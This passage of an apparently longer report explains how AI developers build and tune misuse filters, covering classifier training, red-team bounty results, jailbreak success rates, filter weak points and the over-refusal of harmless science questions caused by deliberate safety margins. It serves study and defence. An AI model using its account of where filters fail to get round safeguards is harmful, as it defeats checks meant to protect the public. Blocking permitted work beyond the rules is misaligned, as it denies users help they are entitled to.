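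OpenAI is more specific than Google, and its biology levels resemble Anthropic's. "High" concerns a novice working with a known pathogen, and "Critical" concerns an expert trying to create a new one. OpenAI has not placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in biology, so it and Anthropic faced broadly similar levels of danger when they released Astra and Fable 5, but they chose very different boundaries for their filters.

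OpenAI thinks a novice would probably need repeated advice on the specific problems they run into at several stages of making a weapon. It therefore worries more about continued practical help than about one bad answer. Its filter restricts help that would make dual-use laboratory work easier, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, improving a way to grow or modify a toxin, or scaling up a restricted process.

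A student who asked Fable 5 in June how a virus enters a cell would probably have got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, because the question was about biology. The question does not resemble any of OpenAI's examples, so the student could expect an answer from Astra. A vaccine researcher with a failing virus culture would have trouble with either model. The August update brought the two boundaries closer, but Anthropic still blocks broad fields, while OpenAI describes particular kinds of help.

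OpenAI's approach leaves people free to learn about biology, but it depends more heavily on OpenAI being right about what attackers need. A well-resourced group with its own laboratory might need only one good idea, in which case blocking step-by-step assistance would protect less than blocking the field.

The two companies are closer on cybersecurity. OpenAI intends ordinary users to get help with threat modelling, secure code review, patching and general defence. Its tests suggest it is quite strict about proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be used in an attack. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that asked for such an exploit and 7.4% of those involving red-teaming, in which defenders simulate an attack.

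Ordinary users therefore cannot expect much help from either company with exploits or penetration testing. Both companies are also especially concerned about industrial control systems and financial systems. Anthropic puts security assessments of these systems in its high-risk category, and OpenAI uses attacks on them as scenarios when it plans its safeguards.

Anthropic lists malware reverse engineering as benign for everyone, while OpenAI lists malware analysis among the uses for Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted defenders that reduces refusals on some of its models. OpenAI does not rule out malware analysis for ordinary users, but Anthropic more clearly permits it for unvetted users, such as a student who wants to take a virus apart.

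OpenAI's stricter setting for high-risk accounts blocks most of the dual-use requests that the company normally allows. Two people could ask Astra the same question about scanning a network and get different answers because of what OpenAI knows about their past behaviour. An account's history provides some of the context that the question lacks, but a new account has no history to use.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in how they limit the search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's July rules base the limit on how hard a flaw is for other models to find. For users outside its vetted programme, OpenAI restricts the development of exploits that work in a chain and "scaled agentic vulnerability research", in which agents look for flaws on a large scale.

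Scale is easier to detect than uplift because a filter can track how long an agent has been searching and how many programs it has examined without information about what other models can do. A programmer checking a small app is unlikely to reach a limit on either, while someone scanning thousands of programs for a way in probably would. But scale is an imperfect measure of harm, since one flaw in widely used software can be worth more to an attacker than a hundred flaws in obscure programs. OpenAI's limit could miss a short search that finds such a flaw. Anthropic's July rule would forbid that search, but a filter enforcing the rule might fail to detect it.

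## Building the filter

To build a filter, the developer has to turn a list of what to block into a system that can judge requests nobody has written before, in any language, while the user waits. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs much less computation. Both papers deal with narrow filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic later modelled Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter on the same approach.

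### From written rules to a trained classifier

The work starts with the classifier constitution, the written rules for what the classifier should block and allow. Sharma and colleagues published one for chemical weapons. It forbids help with acquiring, producing or delivering the most tightly restricted chemicals under the international treaty on chemical weapons. Its list of permitted topics is much longer and includes how soap is made, how batteries work and how to make a sandwich. The list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to block only help with chemical weapons. Without such examples, it might learn to react to anything sinister.

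The permitted list also helps the classifier catch attacks. When Sharma and colleagues added training examples based on it, the classifier's detection of attacks improved by more than 40%. The list helps because a developer limits how many harmless requests the classifier may block, and a classifier that confuses soap-making with weapons-making can stay within that limit only by letting more real attacks through.

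The researchers then had a "helpful-only" language model write the training examples. This kind of model has not been trained to refuse, and an ordinary model would decline to write the harmful examples. The helpful-only model wrote requests for every category in the constitution, and then answers to them. Another model removed any refusals from the answers, since a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

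The researchers translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, because a classifier trained only on the original examples might recognise only the tidy English that models tend to write. They also added ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

A developer can also have a model invent new attacks. Such data helped the researchers' first classifiers, but they left it out of a later version because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden topics and blurred the boundary. For Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules and varied them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then repeatedly added attacks from its automated systems and gave extra weight to long agent tasks because these make large-scale abuse possible.

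The developer trains the classifier by adjusting an existing language model's weights until its verdicts match the labels on the examples. Sharma and colleagues got the best results from a model that had only learned to predict text. Models with safety training did worse, probably because that training had already taught them to classify harm differently, such as by treating every discussion of explosives as dangerous. Larger classifiers, more data and more varied phrasing all improved detection. The small trained classifiers also stopped more attacks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had only prompted with the task and 32 worked examples.

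The classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within set limits on false positives. One limit allowed the block rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. How strict such limits should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

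Finally, the developer tests the classifier and uses its mistakes to revise the rules. If it keeps blocking questions about developing photographs, for instance, the developer can add photography to the permitted list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Early experiments by Sharma and colleagues suggested that this loop reduces false positives, and Anthropic used it to rewrite Fable 5's biology rules in the summer of 2026. The developer also has to test each new version against old attacks, because a classifier can improve overall while getting worse at stopping one kind of attack.

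### Reading the request, the answer or both

An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. It can stop an openly harmful request at that point, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so an input classifier would also have to process about 97% of the text.

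An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if this estimate passes the threshold. Users can therefore start reading immediately instead of waiting for the filter to check the complete answer.

Training an output classifier is awkward because each label applies to a whole answer, and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. If training pushed the score up from the first word, the classifier would learn to distrust innocent introductions. Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by changing the training target gradually. If s(t) is the classifier's score at token t, they trained on

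p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × (highest score so far),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first every token counts separately, which keeps the training stable. Later the highest score counts, which matches real use, since one high score ends the answer and the system cannot reverse that decision.

If the system checks an answer while it appears, the user may read something dangerous before the system stops it. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks. In 117 of them, the part the user would already have seen was harmful.

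The two classifiers work better together. On a sample of prompts from the researchers' adversarial tests, a model with ordinary safety training gave a harmful answer about 14% of the time. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

However, neither classifier checks the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless, and only the combination revealed the harm. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate of serious bypasses but increased the filter's computation by 50%, because a larger model now processed the answers.

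### A cheap check followed by a costly one

Most exchanges are plainly harmless and don't need a careful reading by a capable classifier. A two-stage filter first checks every exchange with a method that uses little compute, then sends only the suspicious ones to the capable classifier, which uses more.

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The lightweight check uses 1 unit of computing per exchange and flags 5% of harmless exchanges. The heavier classifier uses 100 units per exchange and flags 0.2% of harmless exchanges. Suppose also that the lightweight check flags half of the harmless exchanges that the heavier classifier would wrongly block.

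| | Cheap check alone | Costly classifier alone | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless exchanges blocked | 50,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful exchanges blocked | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| Computing cost in units | 1 million | 100 million | 6 million |

With both stages, the costly classifier runs on about 50,000 exchanges instead of a million, so the total cost falls by 94%. The filter also produces fewer false positives because it blocks an exchange only when both systems flag it. This reduction depends on the systems making different mistakes. If the cheap check also flagged all 2,000 of the costly classifier's false positives, the second stage would still block all of them.

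The arrangement also misses slightly more harm, because an attack that gets past either stage succeeds. Developers can limit this by making the first stage very sensitive. Its false positives use only some computing, since the second stage can still let the exchange through. Anthropic compares this handoff to escalating a request to a manager.

The first two-stage filter that Cunningham and colleagues built used a small language model for the first check, about a third the size of the second classifier. This model sent roughly 10% of traffic on to the second classifier. Because it had to process all the traffic, it accounted for about 77% of the filter's total compute, so the obvious next step was to reduce the compute used by the first check.

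They used a linear probe. As a model generates text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds little computation. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

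Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word would not trigger it. They also gave most weight to the points in an answer where the probe was most confident of harm, so that it was not penalised for treating the harmless beginning of a harmful answer as harmless. The probe also did better when it read every layer of the model than when it read fewer, letting through about 1.4% of stored attacks.

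The probe's mistakes overlapped less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' mistakes did with each other. The final system therefore uses the probe twice. It screens all traffic, and for the exchanges it passes on, the verdict depends on a combined score:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The researchers ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries. Blocking everything the probe escalated would have stopped about 110 times as many queries.

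### The first paper

The first prototype Sharma and colleagues tested was hard to break but impractical to use. Its input and output classifiers were both built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and guarded that same model. The researchers had made it so cautious that it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack the filter and estimate that 183 actively participated. Each participant received ten forbidden questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so they describe the effort as more than 3,000 hours.

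None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. These figures probably overstate the attackers' success, because a long, rambling answer could score well without containing much dangerous detail.

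The researchers traced one report, which had looked like a complete success, to a software bug. The system had been sending users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. A developer therefore has to test the whole system as well as the classifier.

To illustrate how partial protection can help, the researchers imagined a process in which every step has to succeed. With an unguarded model, the attacker completes each step 95% of the time. With the filter on, the attacker gets full detail for 60% of the steps and partial detail, which works half the time, for the rest. The average chance of success per step falls to 77%. Over ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 60% to about 7%, and over 50 steps the researchers estimated that it falls by a factor of about 100,000. Real attackers can ask follow-up questions and correct their mistakes, so the protection would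 probably be weaker in practice.

To reduce refusals, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and trained on more data with more varied phrasing. They also switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to reduce computation. With the prototype's original rules, the improved classifiers had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. The new classifiers also stopped more of a sample of the earlier attacks, but participants had designed those attacks to beat the prototype and might have done better if they had targeted the new version.

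The paper's headline results come from another set of classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons. They reduced the success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation required by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the paper. The fall from 44% to 0.38% is partly due to the narrower focus on chemical weapons. The fall from 44% to 1.74% is a fairer comparison and still a large improvement.

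In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of the filter that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Four participants got answers to all eight, none of them before the sixth day, and one used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier for attackers than a real attack would be. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have retrained them when it noticed an attack. Still, the result shows that a filter can be broken even after thousands of hours of failed attempts.

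### The successor paper

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by paying people to attack them, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as a serious bypass if it got the model to answer at least six of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Attack attempts | Serious bypasses | Bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
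|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, starting with a small language model | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in compute. The final system uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the system in the first paper. The two-stage design accounts for only part of the reduction. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third rows of the table, but a newer classifier and a more efficient pipeline would have cut it by a factor of three without a lightweight first check.

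The evidence on security is encouraging but more limited. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and their only serious bypass took 30 hours to develop. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model, but four attacks on the separate classifiers did this after an average of 27 hours' work, as did one attack on the exchange classifier after 100 hours.

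A single bypass is too few to establish a rate. If the final system had been no stronger than the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious bypasses on average. Assuming bypasses are independent events, the chance of seeing one or none would still have been about 12%. The researchers also replaced half of the questions, changed the payments and guarded different Claude models, so comparing the rows is not a controlled experiment.

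The results also depend on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design with the small language model, but experts outside the programme found some, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

A bypass may also worsen the answers an attacker gets. The researchers applied two attack methods to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA, a test of very difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. This makes a bypass less useful, but the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

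Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first paper's 0.38%, though the older figure comes from a sample of conversations and the newer one is a share of queries. The drop is about a third when measured against the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design, which refused 0.073%. The two-stage system without a probe had a slightly lower rate still, at 0.036%, the rate given in the conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

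### Why the low refusal rates do not carry over to whole fields

A narrow filter can be strict without bothering most people, because few of them ask for anything close to what it blocks. Anthropic gives the example of a filter that should allow a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas. Even if the filter often makes mistakes near that boundary, it makes few overall as long as most people ask about something else.

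The first paper's overall average greatly understates the effect on chemistry. The chemical weapons classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to refusals in general traffic but blocked an extra 3.4% of everyday conversations about chemistry, about nine times as much. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26.05% of the much harder ones from GPQA. Even this narrow filter could have seriously inconvenienced a research chemist.

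Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, and they expect the problem to shrink as models improve. This is plausible for mistakes that come from not understanding the chemistry. But a better classifier won't help when a vaccine team and a weapons team send the same question about a failing virus culture, because a classifier that sees only the question gives both the same score.

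Such cases also make training harder. A developer of a narrow filter can leave out examples too close to the boundary, as Sharma and colleagues did with their automatically generated attacks. In virology or penetration testing, though, much of the real work lies near the boundary, so leaving those examples out would exclude the users most affected by the filter. Probes may add to the difficulty, since Cunningham and colleagues found that theirs flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

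Using two stages also saves less compute when the filter is broad. If a cybersecurity check on a programming service flagged 30% of exchanges instead of 5%, the compute used in the earlier example would rise from 6 million units to about 31 million. Whether the second stage reduces false positives depends on what it is supposed to allow. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a fast first classifier that asks only whether a conversation is about biology, followed by a check that uses more compute. The second check can let a student's question through if the rules permit basic biology. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic wanted to block almost all of biology, so even a perfectly accurate second stage would have blocked the student's question.

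Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives an example from the day after the launch. Fable 5 handed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model, although the same question soon got a normal answer. The question was harmless, so this was a false positive, but the classifier may well have been following its rules. Training it more thoroughly on the same rules could have made it block such questions more reliably.

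The security results are also less reassuring for a broad filter. Both papers focus mainly on people who lack expertise and need detailed answers to many questions. Anthropic widened its biology filter because of well-resourced groups, which might need only one answer. An attack that unlocked a single answer would not count as a serious bypass in the successor paper.

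## Setting how cautious the filter is

A developer makes a filter more cautious by lowering the threshold, the score above which the system blocks an exchange. Anthropic started with a cautious filter for Claude Fable 5 and, according to Axios, expected to send fewer harmless requests to the weaker model as testing continued.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets the threshold for blocking a request far below the point where the request is more likely to be harmful than harmless. It deliberately blocks a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. As Anthropic explained when it put Fable 5 back on sale, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin covers much of the low-risk dual-use category and some plainly benign work.

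Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Classifiers sometimes underestimate how dangerous a request is, but with a wide margin they may still block a harmful request that they score too low.

The margin also limits what an attacker gains from some jailbreaks. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, dangerous requests normally score 80 or more, and the filter blocks everything above 30. An attacker finds a phrasing that lowers scores by 20 points. A request that would have scored 45 now scores 25 and gets an answer, but it was probably harmless. A dangerous request that would have scored 90 now scores 70, so the filter still blocks it. If the threshold had been 75, the same phrasing would have let it through.

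Anthropic uses the term "minor jailbreak" for a bypass that reaches only the margin. As of June 30, it believed that all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 were minor. A margin does little against a universal jailbreak, and it may also fail to stop a skilled scientist whose dangerous question looks like ordinary research, because the score reflects how suspicious a request looks.

A wide margin also makes harmless bypasses more common. Anyone who gets the model to answer a blocked request can report a jailbreak, even if the filter blocks it only as a precaution. Anthropic considered the Amazon researchers' bypass a borderline case of this sort, but the US government still restricted the model. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale so that companies and governments can tell minor bypasses from serious ones.

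### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

Each threshold gives a classifier a miss rate and a false positive rate. If the developer plots these for every threshold, with false positives along the bottom and misses up the side, the points form a curve that slopes down to the right. The curve runs from the left end, where the filter blocks nothing and misses every attack, to the right end, where it blocks everything and misses none.

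Changing the threshold moves the filter along this curve, so the developer can reduce misses only by accepting more false positives. A better classifier has a different curve, closer to the corner where both errors are zero. The developer can then have fewer misses, fewer false positives, or both.

Engineers usually plot the share of attacks caught instead of the share missed, and call the result a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses these curves to judge systems that look for break-ins on computer networks. By the paper's minimum standard, a detector must do better than chance to be worth having. For example, a system that raises the alarm at random on 5% of events will catch 5% of intrusions, so a detector with the same alarm rate has to catch more.

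To show that a new classifier is better, and not merely stricter, a developer can set the old and new classifiers to make one kind of error at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's older pair of classifiers with the single exchange classifier by setting both systems to refuse 0.1% of the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. The exchange classifier halved the rate of serious bypasses, and the researchers could be fairly confident that it had not done so merely by blocking more. On Anthropic's real traffic, however, the older pair refused nearly twice as large a share of queries as the exchange classifier did. A threshold chosen on one set of conversations can produce a different refusal rate on another, so a developer should check it on its own users' requests.

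Claude Fable 5.1 shows the difference between moving a threshold and improving a filter. Anthropic gave the model a wider safety margin because it was better at cyberattacks, but still expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Lowering the threshold alone would have increased false positives, but Anthropic had also updated the classifiers and relaxed its rules on finding vulnerabilities.

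The comparison depends partly on what counts as a false positive. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic defines it as a use "the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, a harmless request that the company deliberately blocks as part of the margin might not count, although the user loses just as much as when the block is unintended.

### When to block a request

A developer can decide whether to block a request by comparing the expected cost of each choice. Let p be the chance that the request is harmful, C(miss) the cost of answering a harmful request, and C(false positive) the cost of blocking a harmless one. Answering costs p × C(miss) on average, and blocking costs (1 − p) × C(false positive). The developer should therefore block the request when

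p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false positive).

If missing a harmful request does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. It can therefore be right to block requests that are almost certainly harmless, which is the reason for a safety margin. Anthropic used the same reasoning to choose its launch setting for biology.

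The classifier's score may overstate the probability the rule needs, because developers often train classifiers on a mixture with far more harmful examples than real traffic contains. A score of 50% may therefore correspond to a much smaller chance of harm. The developer can correct for this by starting with how common harmful requests are in real traffic. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a particular kind of request is 1,000 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, then the chance that a request of that kind is harmful is about 1 in 100.

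The rule can also justify different thresholds for different people. A vetted virologist is less likely than an anonymous user to be planning an attack, so p is lower for the same question. This is consistent with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), in which Anthropic continues to offer everyone the filtered model and vetted organisations the less restricted one. Thresholds can also differ between subjects, because a miss in biology could do far more harm than a miss in most areas of cybersecurity.

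### A worked example

In this invented example, a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, 10 of them harmful. The developer can choose a loose setting that catches 90% of harmful sessions and flags 0.5% of harmless ones, or a strict setting that catches 99% and flags 5%.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions caught | 9 | 9.9 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 1 | 0.1 |
| Harmless sessions blocked | About 5,000 | About 50,000 |
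| Share of blocked sessions that are harmful | About 1 in 560 | About 1 in 5,050 |

The fractional numbers of misses are averages. The strict setting blocks about 45,000 more harmless sessions than the loose setting and prevents 0.9 more misses, so it blocks about 50,000 more harmless sessions for each additional miss it prevents. It is therefore better only if a miss does more than about 50,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless session.

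A developer who compares only these two settings may overlook a better one between them. A middle setting might catch 97% of harmful sessions and flag 2% of harmless ones. Moving from loose to middle would then block about 21,000 extra harmless sessions for each miss prevented, while moving from middle to strict would block about 150,000, because the middle setting already catches most of the attacks that are easy to recognise. The next table gives the total harm from errors at each setting, counting one false positive as one unit.

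| Cost of one miss | Loose | Middle | Strict | Cheapest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15,000 | 23,000 | 51,000 | Loose |
| 40,000 | 45,000 | 32,000 | 54,000 | Middle |
| 100,000 | 105,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | Middle |
| 500,000 | 505,000 | 170,000 | 100,000 | Strict |

If a miss does 100,000 units of harm, the strict setting is better than the loose one but worse than the middle one. The developer should therefore check the effect of each small tightening of the filter, and stop when the next one would do more harm than it prevents.

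### How a fallback changes the answer

A fallback makes each false positive less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. Suppose a miss is 40,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless session outright. The middle of the three settings then does the least total harm. If a fallback makes each false positive a fifth as bad, a miss becomes 200,000 times as bad as a false positive, and the strict setting does the least total harm. The developer can then justify blocking 30,000 more harmless sessions, even though the filter is no more accurate.

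Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, calls a fallback to Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal". In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi says that for people who dislike being sent to Opus 5% of the time, the practical alternative to accepting Fable's filter is to use Opus all the time.

This is a good argument for using Fable despite its filter, but it does not settle how strict the filter should be. A developer that has decided to release the model can still choose between interrupting 5% of sessions and interrupting 1%. The extra interruptions are still a drawback even if every customer prefers Fable to Opus. thezvi also wants Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1% and then 0.1%, but accepts that this is hard and understands why the company prioritizes avoiding misses.

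A fallback model is also more useful to some users than to others. Opus 4.8 may explain a blood test nearly as well as Fable 5, so a patient loses little, but a researcher who needs the stronger model for a difficult analysis may lose most of what they paid for. An average loss per false positive doesn't show this difference.

### Why nearly everyone blocked is innocent

In the worked example, about 99.8% of the sessions that the loose setting blocks are harmless, as are about 99.98% of those that the strict setting blocks. The filter detects attacks quite well, but harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so even a small error rate produces thousands of false positives.

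People often overlook how rare something is when they test for it, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson explains it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If the detector catches every intrusion and gives a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Catching fewer intrusions makes much less difference. If the detector catches only 70% of them at the lower false alarm rate, about 58% of its alarms are still real.

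By this standard, an AI filter would have to be very precise. For half of the blocked sessions in the worked example to be harmful, a filter that caught 90% of attacks could block only 9 harmless sessions in a million, whereas the loose setting blocks about 5,000.

But a filter can be useful even when almost all its alarms are false. Axelsson worried that a security officer who has to investigate each alarm will start to ignore them if most are false. A filter blocks requests automatically, so it keeps working however many of its alarms are false. Each false alarm does block a user's harmless request, and the developer has to decide how many of these to accept to prevent one harmful answer.

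Employees who review blocked sessions to decide which accounts to suspend face the same problem as the security officer. With the strict setting, they would read about 5,000 harmless sessions for every harmful one. They need more evidence to narrow the search, such as repeated attempts to rephrase the same dangerous request.

Rare misuse can also make a poor filter look effective. Even with no filter, 99.999% of the sessions in the example would be harmless. So a developer that samples the traffic its filter allows and finds nothing dangerous has learned very little about how many attacks the filter misses.

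### Requests and sessions

Anthropic runs its classifiers on every user request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so mistakes add up over a session just as they do over the steps of an agent's job. If a filter wrongly blocks a share f of harmless requests, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken block in a session of n requests is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a filter wrongly interrupts 0.1% of requests, a session of 50 requests has about a 4.9% chance of being interrupted. A company could truthfully report either error rate, and customers who saw only the figures might think they were for two very different products.

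In practice, mistaken blocks cluster in certain sessions, because some users work on sensitive subjects all day. Imagine 1,000 sessions of 50 requests each, with 50 mistaken blocks in total. The filter mistakenly blocks 0.1% of requests however those blocks are distributed. If each block falls in a different session, the filter interrupts 5% of sessions. If all of them fall in one virologist's session, it interrupts only 0.1% of sessions, but that virologist can't get anything done. The request rate and the session rate together therefore show how concentrated the blocks are better than either does alone.

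Fable 5's launch figure was less than 5% of sessions, while Cunningham and colleagues reported 0.05% of queries for their narrow weapons filter. Dividing the first figure by the second would greatly exaggerate the difference between the filters, because a session can contain many queries.

The decision rule also needs consistent units. The worked example counts harmful sessions missed and harmless sessions blocked. If the developer applied a per-request false positive rate to a count of sessions, it could underestimate the number of interrupted sessions almost 50-fold when each session contains 50 requests. The developer also has to decide how much of an attack can get through before it counts as missed, because a filter may allow one suspicious message and catch the attack two messages later.

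### Attackers who keep trying

Attackers can also keep trying, so a filter that is very effective against a single request may only delay them. If a filter catches 99% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. After 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%.

Suspending accounts limits the number of attempts. If the developer closes an account after five blocked attempts, the attacker has about a 4.9% chance of success with each account and would need about 20 accounts on average. Needing that many accounts is only a nuisance if opening one takes two minutes, but it may be enough to stop most people if each one requires a new verified identity.

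The developer can't close every account that triggers the filter five times, because a virologist may trigger it that often in a morning of ordinary work. An attacker may show a different pattern, such as repeatedly disguising the same request after the filter blocks it. To recognise this, the developer has to monitor activity across the whole account.

Attempts are not really independent either. An attacker who repeats the same wording will probably be blocked again, while one who learns from each block may do better on the next attempt. Anthropic's launch post describes an internal test that gave an automated attacker 400 turns and let it restart or go back whenever the filter blocked it. This tests persistence more realistically than 400 unrelated requests would.

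### Numbers nobody knows

The decision rule is simple, but nobody has reliable figures to put into it. In the worked example, which assumes 10 harmful sessions per million, the strict setting is better than the loose one if a miss does more than 50,000 times as much harm as a false positive. That threshold would rise to 500,000 if only 1 session per million were harmful and fall to 5,000 if 100 were. Developers can't easily measure the rate of harmful sessions because they don't know about the attacks they miss.

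The cost of a miss is even less certain. Suppose a false positive costs a user $2, and a miss has a one in a million chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. A miss then costs $1 million on average, or 500,000 times as much as a false positive, and the strict setting is justified. If the chance is one in a billion, a miss costs $1,000 on average, or 500 times as much, and even the loose setting may be too cautious. No experiment can show which figure is right, so reasonable people could choose very different thresholds. The cost of a false positive is easier to estimate, because the developer can ask users and see what they do after being blocked.

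Determined attackers also change the curve, because a developer measures its catch rate on attacks it has, while attackers look for new ones. Axelsson describes an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA in which intrusion detectors caught far fewer new attacks than familiar ones. A 99% catch rate on old attacks may therefore fall sharply after release, and a publicly shared jailbreak can also increase the number of people who try to get past the filter. A wide safety margin helps if the new attack makes dangerous requests look only slightly safer.

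Even with these uncertainties, the rule can help check whether a developer's position is consistent. A company that chooses the strict setting over the loose one is acting as if a miss is at least 50,000 times as bad as a false positive, given its estimate of how common misuse is. Critics can then dispute that number instead of arguing about whether the filter seems too cautious.

### Measuring how long an attack takes

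A developer can also set a limit on total risk and show that its safeguards keep the risk below it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The method measures safeguards by how much time they cost an attacker. The developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long it takes. Experts estimate how many people would attempt an attack each year, how long they would keep trying, and how likely they would be to succeed with and without the model. The yearly risk is

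attempts per year × average chance of success × damage from each success.

The calculation accounts for the safeguards by lowering an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model could make Q useful requests a day, so that r requests would take r/Q days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to make the same progress, and some people will give up before then.

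In an invented example, half of the would-be attackers give up after one month and half after four. Without the model, their chances of success are 0.1% and 1%, an average of 0.55%. With an unguarded model, the chances are 2% and 6%, an average of 4%. If safeguards add three months to work that takes one month with the unguarded model, the patient attackers reach a 2% chance after four months, while the others give up before the model helps them and stay at 0.1%. The average is then 1.05%, so the guarded model adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with 3.45 for the unguarded one.

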